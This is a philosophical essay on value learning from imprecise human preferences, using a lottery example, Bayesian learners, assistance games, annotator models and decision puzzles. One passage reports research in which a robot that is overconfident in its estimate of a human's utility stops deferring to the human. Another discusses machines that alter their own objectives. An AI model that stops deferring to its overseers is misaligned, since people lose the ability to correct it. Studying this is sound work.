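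To derive an exact value from ideal reflection, an opponent of Thoma would have to show that every acceptable way of reflecting ends at the same sum, and that it does so because of the respondent's present attitudes. If a year of lessons in probability led everyone to value the lottery at £27.80, the lessons might only have taught people to ignore risk. The opponent doesn't have to show that anyone could find out where reflection would end, since an exact value could exist without being discoverable.

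Thoma argues that people's attitudes *may* leave several exact preferences open, which does not show that such an end point never exists. She also recognises that someone with independent reasons to believe in an inner rational agent need not commit the fallacy. In that case, those reasons support the exact value, and the claim that people ought to be rational adds no further support.

It may even be uniquely rational to respond to unsettled attitudes without forming an exact preference. Thoma compares preferences with beliefs. Some philosophers think that any body of evidence permits only one rational response, and their view is more plausible because that response can be to suspend judgment. The equivalent for preferences would be a gap, which expected utility theory forbids. If we drop that prohibition, reflection could lead every version of the respondent to conclude that they have no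 exact preference between the lottery and £25.

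## What a value learner can infer from imprecise choices

A value learner observes only the respondent's choices, such as taking £25 on Monday and keeping the lottery on Tuesday. These choices don't show whether reflection would give the respondent an exact value for the lottery. The learner's designers have to decide in advance how it should interpret them, and the two interpretations lead to different decisions.

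### One unknown function or a set of functions

On the ignorance reading, the respondent has one utility function and the learner doesn't know which one it is. The learner gives each candidate function a probability and revises it after every choice, using Bayes' rule:

new probability of *u* ∝ old probability of *u* × chance of that choice if *u* is the true function,

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

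On the indeterminacy reading, a set of functions replaces the single one, as in the model Nielsen and Rigotti used. The respondent prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel to standard utility theory that does not assume complete preferences. Aumann (1964) later reported that one of its theorems was false as stated and gave conditions under which it holds. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, provided the prizes meet a technical condition, as sums of money between two limits do.

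Suppose there are three functions, on which the lottery is worth £24, £25 and £26, with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. The same numbers mean different things in the two models:

| | One unknown function | A set of functions |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own value for the lottery | One of the three sums | No exact sum |
| The weighted average, £25.10 | The learner's best estimate of that value | An average of admissible values |
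| £25.50 or the lottery? | A 70% chance that they prefer £25.50 | No preference |
| The same question if the £26 function's weight falls to 1% | A 99% chance that they prefer £25.50 | Still no preference |
| Complete information about the respondent | Leaves one function | Leaves all three |

In the second model, the 30% might be how often the respondent acts on the £26 valuation, in which case it is a good forecast of their choices. Or it might measure how much the considerations behind that valuation matter to them. As with sharpenings, it can't be the chance that the £26 function is the true one.

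*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) sketches an AI agent based on the second model. It would contain several reward models, each giving slightly different exact weights to the person's objectives, and would treat a choice as hard whenever they disagreed. Wang contrasts this with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers many possible weights but assumes that one set is correct. The two programs might look much the same, so an engineer who saw the reward models disagree about the lottery could either collect more data to find out which was right or conclude that none was.

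A learner can also be uncertain about which set of values is admissible for the respondent. It might assign a 70% probability to a range of £23.50 to £26.50 and a 30% probability to a range of £24 to £26. These are ordinary probabilities, although they are too exact if the ends of the range are vague. Benavoli and colleagues argue that many researchers confuse uncertainty about a person's preferences with imprecision in those preferences, and that a standard Bayesian learner can handle both.

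To demonstrate this, they simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep both options whenever each was better on one function. From 100 such choices, the learner recovered both functions, apart from differences of scale that would not change any choice. But these data showed directly which options the person could not rank, whereas most value learners have only data from choices in which the person had to pick one option.

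### Estimating the value of the lottery

Suppose a learner knows that the respondent prefers the lottery to £23 and prefers £27 to the lottery, but has no data on the sums in between. The learner assumes a hidden value and treats every value from £23 to £27 as equally likely. Its estimate is then £25, with a standard deviation of £1.15.

The respondent supplied the ends of this range, £23 and £27, but the estimate of £25 comes from the designers' assumption that all the values between them are equally likely. If the designers had assumed that the probability rises steadily from zero at £23, their estimate would have been £25.67. If they had assumed that it falls steadily to zero at £27, their estimate would have been £24.33. Nothing the respondent said favours one of these estimates over the others.

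To learn more, the system needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in machine learning, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. The chance that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *c*).

If β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they choose the better option more and more reliably. Measure utility in pounds, let β be 2, and suppose the lottery is worth £25 to the respondent. The chance that they keep it when someone offers £*x* is then

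1 / (1 + e^((*x* − 25)/0.50)).

This is a logistic curve with a scale of £0.50.

Now suppose the learner offers £25 ten times, and the respondent keeps the lottery five times and takes the money five times. A noisy chooser who values the lottery at exactly £25 has a 50% chance of choosing each option every time, and so does someone who has no preference and picks at random. Under both explanations, the probability of the respondent's exact sequence of choices is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The learner therefore has no reason to favour one explanation over the other, and repeating the offer at the same price would not help.

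Evenly split choices would still make the learner more confident, because it assumes that the respondent has a hidden value for the lottery. A noisy chooser who valued the lottery at £26 would produce the same sequence about once in 78,000 attempts, so the learner nearly rules out £26. The standard deviation of its estimate falls from £1.15 to about 33p, and would be about 10p after 100 evenly split choices. If the respondent was picking at random, the learner has derived that precise estimate from the equivalent of 100 coin tosses.

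### Picking that looks like noise

Offering different sums is more informative. The table shows how often a noisy chooser who values the lottery at £25 keeps it, compared with a "flat" picker who is equally likely to choose either option throughout the range:

| Sum offered | Noisy chooser keeps the lottery | Flat picker keeps the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| £24 | 88% | 50% |
| £24.50 | 73% | 50% |
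| £25 | 50% | 50% |
| £25.50 | 27% | 50% |
| £26 | 12% | 50% |

Suppose the learner offers £24 ten times and £26 ten times. If the respondent keeps the lottery nine times at £24 and once at £26, the noisy chooser is about 1,500 times as likely as the flat picker to make those choices. If the respondent keeps it five times at each price, the flat picker is nearly 6,000 times as likely as the noisy chooser to make them. A much noisier chooser might also split almost evenly at £24 and £26, but would then waver at £23 and £27 too, where the respondent is sure.

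So a learner can sometimes detect flat picking, but people without a preference need not pick this way. As the sum approaches £27, the money may draw their attention more often. Or they may act each time on whichever admissible value comes to mind. If these values cluster around £25 with the same spread as the noisy chooser's errors, the respondent will keep the lottery exactly as often as the noisy chooser at every price in the table. More choices would not help the learner tell the two apart.

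People with imprecise preferences can still choose with perfect consistency. Someone who always takes the money when in doubt would keep the lottery at £23 and give it up at £23.50. To the learner, they would look like a person who values the lottery at between £23 and £23.50 and never makes a mistake. Consistent choices are therefore no better evidence of a hidden value than noisy ones, unless the learner knows why they are consistent.

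### Why behaviour is not enough

The difficulty is more general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* describes what the person wants, and a *planner* turns those wants into actions, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

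One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. On this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. Applied to the lottery respondent, they include the following:

- The respondent wants nothing at all, and their planner produces the same choices whatever they want.
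- The respondent wants to make exactly the choices they make, and does so perfectly.
- The respondent wants to avoid making exactly those choices, and fails every time.

A sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally simple, in which the respondent wants the opposite and their planner always works against them. Even knowing what the respondent would choose at every price would not rule out such alternatives. The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

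The first absurd explanation resembles picking, since an observer learns nothing from the respondent's choices about what they want. But a person with a preference gap still has many clear preferences outside it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show only that an observer can't identify a reward function from behaviour alone, even if everyone has an exact one. On the indeterminacy reading, there is sometimes no exact function to identify.

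Goodman (2021) draws this contrast in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Goodman accepts Chang's view that options can be on a par and infers that a person's preferences may not be settled until they choose. If someone takes the apple pie instead of the lemon sorbet, we can't conclude that they find it at least as tasty. Goodman also says that if Chang is right, humans have nothing like a reward function, which seems too strong. The respondent clearly prefers the lottery to £20 and £30 to the lottery, and each function in their set gets all such comparisons right. They lack only a single function that also gets the comparisons in between right.

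If there is a hidden value, better assumptions about human error would help a learner infer it. Tan and colleagues suggest *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A learner that assumed this would expect hurried people to make certain kinds of mistake, and it would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. If the respondent's choices became steadier after five minutes of thinking, the learner would treat the earlier ones as failed attempts to act on an existing preference. That would be wrong if the respondent had formed the preference during those five minutes.

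### Assistance games

The assumption of a hidden value has practical consequences in the assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to serve a human whose utility function it doesn't know. In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, which builds on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, the robot can carry out a plan immediately, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either approves the plan or switches the robot off.

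For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to make the human £4 better off or £2 worse off. Acting immediately is worth £1 on average. Deferring to a human who always knows which it is and decides correctly is worth £2, because the human approves the plan only when it is good. But if the human decides wrongly 40% of the time, deferring is worth only

0.5 × 0.6 × £4 − 0.5 × 0.4 × £2 = £0.80,

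so the robot does better by acting.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on its own uncertainty. If it is certain that the plan is worth £4, deferring to an error-prone human only risks losing that value. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their basic version of the game, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility never does best by deferring to an error-prone human. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences, and a robot that used only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

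Forced choices can make a person look error-prone when they are not. Suppose the respondent has two ways of valuing the lottery, a cautious one that puts it at £23.50 and a bold one that puts it at £26.50, and neither is more correct. When forced to choose, they weigh the two roughly equally, but the weights vary slightly each time. The resulting values might average £25 with a standard deviation of 30p. The respondent would then take £25.30 about 84% of the time and keep the lottery otherwise.

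The robot would infer from this a hidden value of £25 and errors of about 30p. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a rational person who combines two utility functions with slightly varying weights. A robot that is too sure of its estimate may then stop consulting the person.

The apparent errors are largest where the two utility functions disagree most. If the cautious and bold values were only £1 apart, the same variation in weights would produce errors of about 10p. A learner could look for this pattern, but finding it would not be conclusive, because people with a hidden value might also make larger mistakes when the considerations conflict.

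Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that options are incomparable. They prove that if the human is rational and can do this, no other action is clearly better for the robot than deferring to the human. They assume that the human has several utility functions, so their result shows how to avoid misreading such a person, but not how many people have several.

### One score for every response

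Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a single score, and the chance that an annotator chooses one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. With two options, that chance follows the same logistic curve as in the lottery example. If annotators choose each of two responses half the time, the model scores the responses as equally good.

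A value learner that gives each response a single score has trouble when a small improvement to a response doesn't change how often annotators choose it over a very different one. Suppose A and B are two very different responses, and A+ is a slightly better version of A. Annotators choose A+ over A 88% of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. If A and B had equal scores, A+ should also beat B 88% of the time, so no set of single scores can fit all three results.

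Training would produce a compromise. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B exactly halfway between A and A+:

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 88% | 75% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 63% |
| B over A | 50% | 63% |

The model understates the one clear preference in the data and adds two that the annotators did not show. A developer would see only the scores, which put all three responses in a precise order. The poor fit is a useful warning, but it could also arise if the annotators had hidden preferences and found dissimilar responses much harder to compare than similar ones.

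One solution is to let annotators report that they can't rank two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) write in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers commonly discard such answers as failures of the annotator. Drago and colleagues instead designed a learner that accepts four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Each option has a separate score for every objective, such as a car's speed and its safety.

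In one simple version of the model, an annotator compares two routes on speed and safety. If the first route is 3 points better on both, the annotator has an 84% chance of preferring it. If it is 3 points better on speed but 3 points worse on safety, the annotator has a 94% chance of calling the routes incomparable. If the routes match on both objectives, the most likely answer is "equivalent", at 48%. When two routes have the same total score, the answer can therefore depend on whether one is faster and the other safer.

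This flexibility has two drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they want can have a convex training objective, one shaped like a single bowl, so training may settle on scores that are not the best available. The designers also have to decide in advance how many objectives there are.

The learner still has to interpret the answer "incomparable". Drago and colleagues distinguish annotators who give it because they lack information, find the question ambiguous or are somewhat irrational from those who see a real conflict between the options. The model deals only with real conflicts, but both groups would use the same label. Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish incomparability from uncertainty or indifference. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants did seem to distinguish not knowing from indifference, but people in their follow-up test also answered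 "don't know" when they merely lacked facts.

Tan and colleagues mention other ways to represent gaps, including vectors of rewards and ranges of utility. A learner that stored only a range of utility for each option could lose clear preferences, such as the one between the lotteries with top prizes of £35 and £36. A set of complete functions would preserve these preferences.

### One choice with several histories

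Wang gives an example of how little a single choice reveals. Someone is deciding between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. They choose Lisbon. There are at least three possible histories:

- They preferred Lisbon from the start.
- They found the cities incommensurable and picked Lisbon arbitrarily.
- They had no preference at first but formed one for Lisbon by thinking about it.

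Wang points out that a system trained on the choice alone can't tell which of these happened. The ignorance reading adds a fourth possibility, that the person discovered a hidden preference for Lisbon. Wang leaves this out, having set aside but not argued against the view that hard choices are hard only because of ignorance.

Which differences matter depends on the learner's purpose. A travel assistant that has to book the right holiday next month can treat someone who has just formed a preference for Lisbon like someone who always had one. Its only mistake would be to assume that someone who picked Lisbon without preferring it wants Lisbon again. But a researcher studying what people wanted before they thought about the question must also distinguish forming a preference from discovering one.

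It also matters whether the assistant prompted the thinking, because its question can shape the preference the user forms. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you rather save money or see something unforgettable?" and the user decides on Barcelona. If it had asked whether they would rather relax or spend the weekend in queues, they might have decided on Lisbon. Either preference could be sincere and lasting, but the assistant would be wrong to report that its question had revealed what the user wanted all along.

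### When a precise answer is justified

A value learner may report an exact value as the person's own if three conditions hold:

- **A hidden value exists.** Something about the person makes one exact value the right one. It isn't enough that rationality requires them to have some exact value, as the precision fallacy shows.
- **The data carry traces of it.** The learner would have seen different data if the value had been different, and it can separate the effect of the value from the effects of bias and habit.
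- **Asking does not create it.** The person had the value before the learner's questions led them to form one.

The riskless mirror of the £35 lottery meets all three for anyone who wants as much money as possible. That aim fixes its value at £27.80, and the question doesn't create it. A learner may therefore report £27.80 even if the person chose £25 instead. For the lottery itself, what the learner may report depends on why the respondent is unsure:

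| Explanation | Does a hidden value exist? | Do the data carry traces of it? | Could asking create an answer? | What the learner may report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Yes, if the person's tastes are settled | Yes, once they have the facts | Unlikely | An exact value, once they have the facts |
| Noise around a settled preference | Yes | Yes, if the errors average out or the learner can correct for bias | Possibly, if questions change how they think | An exact value with a margin of error |
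| Epistemicism with one exact point of equality | Yes | Not to the penny | It could prompt a new preference | A range |
| Epistemicism with a sharply bounded gap | No | Only of the clear preferences | Yes | The clear preferences and roughly where they stop |
| Vagueness | No particular value | Only of the clear preferences | Yes | The comparisons that hold on every sharpening |
| Parity, rough equality or incomparability, but the person has an exact preference, like Anna | Yes | Yes, if they choose by it | Unlikely, if they already had it | Their exact preference, but not that the option is better |
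| Parity, rough equality or incomparability, and the person has a gap, like Ben | No | Only of the clear preferences | Yes | The clear preferences and a gap |
| The person forms a preference while answering | Not beforehand | Only of the new preference | Yes | The new preference, from that point on |

A learner that has only choices to work from is in the best position when the choices are noisy but the preference behind them is settled. Even then, it needs evidence that the preference was settled, which the choices alone can't provide. It would have some evidence if answers converged from several different starting points, or if the value stayed the same when the learner changed how it asked.

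Most practical decisions do not require conditions this strict. If someone offers £30 for the lottery, the learner can recommend accepting whichever row of the table applies, because the respondent clearly prefers the money. The learner needs an exact value only for offers inside the doubtful range.

### Exact numbers as conventions

Engineers could reply that a program that ranks options needs a score for each, whether or not the person has an exact value for it. Scoring the lottery at £25 may take less computation than keeping a set of functions and work nearly as well.

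This is a good reason to use £25, provided that the system labels it as a convention. If the system instead takes £25 to be the respondent's true value, and they later turn down £25.50 for the lottery, it will record a mistake and may try to correct it. Labelling £25 as a convention removes the reason to treat that refusal as a mistake. The system should also be open to using a different number if someone gives a good reason, such as wanting to protect people from risk.

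Whether imprecision is labelled ignorance or indeterminacy matters more when people's values are added together. Suppose 1,000 people each own the £35 lottery, and each is unsure about every sum between £23 and £27. If each has a hidden value, and these values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the lotteries are worth about £25,000 to them in total, with a standard deviation of only £37, because the individual uncertainties largely cancel out. But if every value in the range is admissible for each person, any total from £23,000 to £27,000 is admissible.

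Now a company offers to buy all the lotteries for £25.50 each, or £25,500 in total. On the first model, the owners as a group are almost certain to gain by selling, but on the second it is unsettled whether any of them would gain.

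## How to choose for someone whose preference has a gap

An assistant acting for the lottery respondent has to accept or refuse the company's £25.50, even if it can't justify reporting an exact value for the lottery. The right advice is the same under both readings for offers outside the doubtful range, but differs for offers inside it.

Suppose the assistant assumes that the lottery has a hidden value to the respondent, equally likely to be anywhere from £23 to £27. Its best estimate is £25, so it should accept £25.50 instead of the lottery, which leaves the respondent 50p better off on average. If there is no hidden value, the respondent prefers neither option and the assistant may choose either. This follows from a rule that Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find very plausible for choices without risk: never choose an option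 that is worse than another available option. If the choice were between the lottery, £25 and £25.50, the rule would exclude only £25, which the ignorance reading also excludes.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the offer is exactly £25. On the ignorance reading, the money may then be worth up to £2 more or up to £2 less to the respondent than the lottery, with every difference in between equally likely. Without further information, accepting and refusing are equally good bets. If the assistant could learn the difference, it would accept whenever the money was worth more. That would happen half the time, with an average gain of £1, so learning the difference is worth

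0.5 × £1 + 0.5 × £0 = £0.50.

A question that revealed the difference would be worth asking if the respondent valued the time and trouble of answering it at less than 50p. At an offer of £25.50, the question would be worth only about 28p, because the assistant's guess is already more likely to be right.

But the respondent can't see the hidden value either. Following their answer would be worth 20p if they named the better option 70% of the time, and nothing if they were right only half the time. Someone who has just ticked "not sure" may be right only about half the time. So instead of repeating the question, the assistant may do better to help the respondent think, for example by working out the average payout.

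If the preference is indeterminate, the respondent has no existing answer for the assistant to learn by asking. Asking may still be useful because the respondent may form a preference while thinking about the question, which the assistant can then act on. Or they may simply pick, and their pick authorises the sale. People can object to someone selling their property without permission even if they don't object to the price.

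How much this matters depends on the person, and nobody could calculate it from the range of prices. Many people seem happy to give up small decisions. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, most of the students let a computer pick for them.

The assistant can sensibly ask "Do you want to decide, or shall I?" whether the respondent doesn't know how much they value something or has no definite value for it, but "Which is worth more to you?" is a good question only if there is an answer. The respondent could also give a standing instruction, such as to sell for anything above £24, so that the assistant doesn't have to ask again.

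### Two boxes and a dollar

The advice is harder to work out when the assistant doesn't know what each option will lead to. Hare (2010) introduced a puzzle about this in *Take the sugar*. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* retells it with two holiday vouchers, one for skiing in the Alps and one for the beach. You have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to either one would not change that. A coin toss decides which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes. You then see someone add a dollar to the right-hand box.

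| Coin | Left box | Right box | Your preference between the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Skiing | Beach and $1 | None |
| Tails | Beach | Skiing and $1 | None |

Do you have to take the right box? Suppose that on one sharpening of your preferences the skiing holiday is worth *s* dollars and the beach holiday *b* dollars. The left box is then worth (*s* + *b*)/2 on average, and the right box is worth

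(*s* + 1)/2 + (*b* + 1)/2 = (*s* + *b*)/2 + 1.

The right box is better by a dollar whatever *s* and *b* are, so it is the better choice on every sharpening. Yet you know that if you opened both boxes, you would not prefer the contents of the right one.

Hare saw powerful arguments on both sides. If you would have no preference after looking inside, it seems you may follow your better-informed self and take either box. But the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and you know of no reason to take the left one.

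Hare also compared the puzzle with a simpler case. A single box holds one of the two vouchers, and you can take it with or without a dollar. Obviously you should take the dollar. Your chances are the same as in the original puzzle, since taking the dollar gives you an even chance of either holiday plus $1, and leaving it gives you an even chance of either holiday alone. If only those chances matter, you should take the right box in the original puzzle too. Hare leaned towards this answer and defended a theory called *prospectism*, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing your preferences. The left box doesn't have the highest expected utility on any of them, so prospectism rules it out.

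### Why either box might be acceptable

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with *Competitiveness*, the principle that you may choose an option if its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives, however the facts turn out. Both boxes pass this test, but leaving the dollar in the single-box case fails it, because whichever voucher is inside, the holiday with a dollar is better than the same holiday without one.

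Bales and colleagues also replace the coin with a die. In the single-box case, you should still take the dollar even if the box holds the skiing voucher only on a six. But if the right-hand box of the original puzzle holds the skiing voucher only on a six, under prospectism you may take either box, since the left one gives you a much better chance of skiing. They conclude that the single-box case is convincing because the dollar helps whichever voucher is inside, not because of the exact chances.

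Counting reasons one at a time can also go wrong. In another of their examples, your house has burnt down and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. The vouchers are in two boxes, and the right box also has an extra dollar. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. If it lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity adds a suit to each box. You would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher, and only the left box can contain that combination. You should therefore take the left box, even though each box offers a chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar. This is a good objection to Hare's argument from reasons, but it doesn't refute prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and can recommend the left box.

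Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same verdict as Bales and colleagues by considering the purpose of decision theory. Suppose you want to give money to a meals programme or a school arts programme, which are on a par. One office is east and the other west, but you can't remember which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a lift to a man carrying a heavy suitcase. Schoenfield thinks you may still drive west, because expected value matters only as a guide to good outcomes, and you already know that driving east will not lead to a better one.

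Schoenfield doubts that treating the comparison as vague instead would help. A theory that followed every sharpening would still imply that you definitely ought to drive east, even though you know that neither outcome is definitely better. But this seems less strange on the vagueness view than on the parity view. Suppose every sharpening ranks one programme above the other. On each, you have an even chance of reaching the better programme whichever way you drive, and the lift is a bonus. Someone who didn't know which programme was better would be in the same position, and they should clearly offer the lift.

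### Why the dollar might settle it

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you must prefer the right box. They deny that you can always adopt the attitude your better-informed self would have. Suppose one gamble gives you a holiday plus a dollar on heads and the holiday alone on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though you are certain that you would not be indifferent once you knew how the coin had landed. Rabinowicz made the same point in 2022.

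Francis and Gustafsson then look at why people have gaps in their preferences. Someone might be unable to rank a career in law, which pays better, against one in poetry, which is more fulfilling. If the two boxes contain these careers, you have the same chance of getting each career whichever box you choose, but the right box also pays a dollar more. Everything you care about in the careers is then either balanced or in favour of the right box. They think it would be a mistake to ignore this just because you can't rank the careers overall.

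Their formal argument starts with an apple, an orange and some poison. If a coin decides whether you get the apple or the poison, you shouldn't care which side of the coin gives you which. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now imagine four gambles with three equally likely outcomes:

| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
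| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble is the one above it with the poison and one piece of fruit swapped. According to the *Sure-Thing Principle*, you can ignore any outcome that two gambles share, so you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which share outcome 3 and differ only in whether you get the apple or the orange on outcomes 1 and 2. So you shouldn't care which side of a coin gives you the apple and which the orange, even if you can't rank them. The same is true of the holidays, so swapping them between the boxes makes no difference, and adding a dollar makes the right box better.

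Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the very plausible claim about poison. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops a more general impossibility result: no decision theory that allows such gaps can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

Rabinowicz's account of value also supports choosing the right box, the one with the dollar, if rationality permits only complete rankings that maximise expected utility. Every permitted ranking then puts the right box first, so that box is better even though neither holiday is better than the other.

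An assistant can act without settling the dispute, because nobody in it thinks you must take the left box. Hare, Francis and Gustafsson favour the right box, which contains the dollar, while Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues allow either. Always taking the dollar is therefore permissible on all these views. After 1,000 such choices, an assistant that did so would probably have about as many holidays of each kind as one that chose at random, and about $500 more.

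### Swaps that lose money

A series of choices can leave someone worse off even if each one is acceptable by itself. Suppose the respondent has £25.50. The assistant swaps it for the lottery, which is allowed because the respondent prefers neither to the other. It then swaps the lottery for £25, which is allowed for the same reason. The respondent now has £25, although they clearly preferred £25.50.

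No fixed hidden value could make both swaps right, so an assistant that stuck to one estimate of that value would never make both, even if the estimate was wrong.

Bales and colleagues describe how someone could repeatedly exploit such an agent. In the lottery example, the respondent would pay 10p to exchange £25 for £25.50, swap the £25.50 for the lottery, swap the lottery for £25 and start again, losing 10p each round.

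One remedy is for the assistant to record what it gives up and refuse any option if the respondent prefers something on the record to it. Having given up £25.50, the assistant would then refuse to exchange the lottery for £25. It does not need an exact value for the lottery, but it must clear the record if the respondent's preferences change.

A record of past choices isn't always enough, so the assistant also has to look ahead. Suppose the respondent has the lottery and can sell it only once, for £25 today or £25.50 tomorrow. Selling today breaks no rule about past choices, but it is clearly worse than selling tomorrow. Agents that follow the "Caprice Rule", described in the online discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, can avoid such losses without complete preferences, but only if they take later trades into account.

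The economist Truman Bewley proposed a simpler rule in 1986: keep what you have unless you clearly prefer the alternative. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent who follows this rule as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. If one member values the lottery at £23.50 and another at £26.50, the first will veto swapping £25.50 for the lottery, so the losing series can't begin.

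This protection has two drawbacks. A respondent who starts with the lottery will keep it when offered £25 for it, and one who starts with £25 will keep the money, so whoever sets the starting point effectively makes the choice. The rule can also block trades that are clearly good when taken together. Suppose the respondent has the lottery, and the assistant can sell it for £25 and buy an identical one for £24. The member with the higher valuation vetoes the sale, and the member with the lower valuation vetoes the purchase. If the assistant made both trades, the respondent would still have a lottery and £1 more. The assistant should therefore judge related offers as a package.

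An agent could also avoid these problems by making its preferences complete, for instance by committing in advance to accept certain trades with fixed probabilities. That may be sensible for an agent that trades for itself. But if an assistant did this for the respondent, it would replace their gap with a ranking they do not have.

### Returning hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options on a par, and return them to people. As Wang quotes her, the machine "should halt its processing and await human input". She welcomes machines that make decisions for us, but thinks they need to face hard choices as we do if they are to share our values.

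In Chang's view, a machine may toss a coin if its options are incomparable, if the comparison is vague, or if it is uncertain which is better, but not if the options are on a par. This seems too permissive about uncertainty. If the assistant's best estimate of a hidden value is £25, tossing a coin over an offer of £25.50 gives up 25p on average compared with accepting. The proposal also requires the machine to distinguish parity from vagueness and ignorance, which it can't do from choices alone. It would be more practical for the machine to return a choice to the person whenever the choice is important and different admissible ways of weighing the considerations favour different options. Asking makes sense in such cases whether the gap reflects ignorance of a true value or genuine indeterminacy, though for different reasons.

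According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang also argued in a talk in Oxford in February 2025 that machines could predict how a person would commit in a hard choice, but that a prediction can't replace the commitment. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that Ben, if asked, would commit to music. If Ben has a hidden preference, that prediction is useful evidence of it, but if the careers are on a par and he has no preference, the prediction is about a reason he has not yet created. The assistant might enrol him in the right course, but he would not have made music his own by committing to it.

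Chang is leading a project to build such systems. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment program that would flag hard choices between candidates. The hiring committee would then decide which values mattered most, and its answer would also shape the program's later decisions. The team is also prototyping an app that would take people through the values at stake in a personal choice and invite them to commit. The project was planned for one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it tests the idea but does not show that it works at scale.

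If a committee chose an original candidate over a reliable one, the recruitment program should also not favour originality in later cases unless the committee had said it wanted that. The committee may have settled only that case, without forming a general preference.

### Cost, speed and choices too frequent to return

In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren worry about how much data such systems would need. Parity holds between pairs of options and isn't transitive, so they think a program would have to learn about pairs instead of giving each option a score. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs. This may overstate the difficulty. On a model that gives each option a few scores, one for every admissible way of weighing its merits, those scores would be enough to work out how each pair compares.

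Speed is a more serious problem. Wang points out that self-driving cars choose a path at every moment, and that handing every hard choice to the passenger would be dangerous and defeat the cars' purpose. If a car made ten choices a second and one in a hundred were hard, it would need a decision from the passenger every ten seconds.

People can sometimes decide on a rule in advance instead. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They measured each policy's effect on total deaths, differences between regions and the distance organs travelled. They eliminated any policy that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers choose a rule, a program can rank patients for each liver without stopping to consult them. They face one hard choice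 instead of thousands, but the rule may decide some cases differently than they would have individually.

If the machine can't ask, it could pick at random. Chang thinks this leaves a hard choice unsettled even when little is at stake. Wang finds it entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often inappropriate for a choice like that of Sartre's student. Wang's view is more convincing for an assistant, since someone who doesn't mind which city they visit gains little from being interrupted.

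A third possibility is that the machine resolves the choice itself. In Wang's account, it would start without a preference and form one through deliberation, changing its own objectives in the process. Wang argues that current systems can't do this as people do. Some can modify their objectives, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

Wang leaves open whether anyone should build machines that can form new preferences. They might be useful where asking is too slow and picking at random seems wrong. If a machine could be accountable for its decisions, forming a preference would connect it to the decision more closely than a random pick would. But a machine that changes its objectives is harder to interpret and could come to pursue goals that people don't share. We may also want to reserve some decisions for people.

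Even if the assistant deliberated well and came to prefer £25.50, the respondent's preference would still have a gap. The assistant would therefore need the respondent's permission to act on its own preference, just as it would need permission to toss a coin.

### When the assistant doesn't know which reading is right

An assistant will rarely know whether the respondent has a hidden value, but sometimes this doesn't matter. Schoenfield says that a chooser should take the improved option as long as the prizes might be equal or one might be better, and that only *knowing* that they are on a par removes the reason to do so. An assistant that is unsure whether the respondent has a hidden preference between the holidays should therefore take the box with the dollar.
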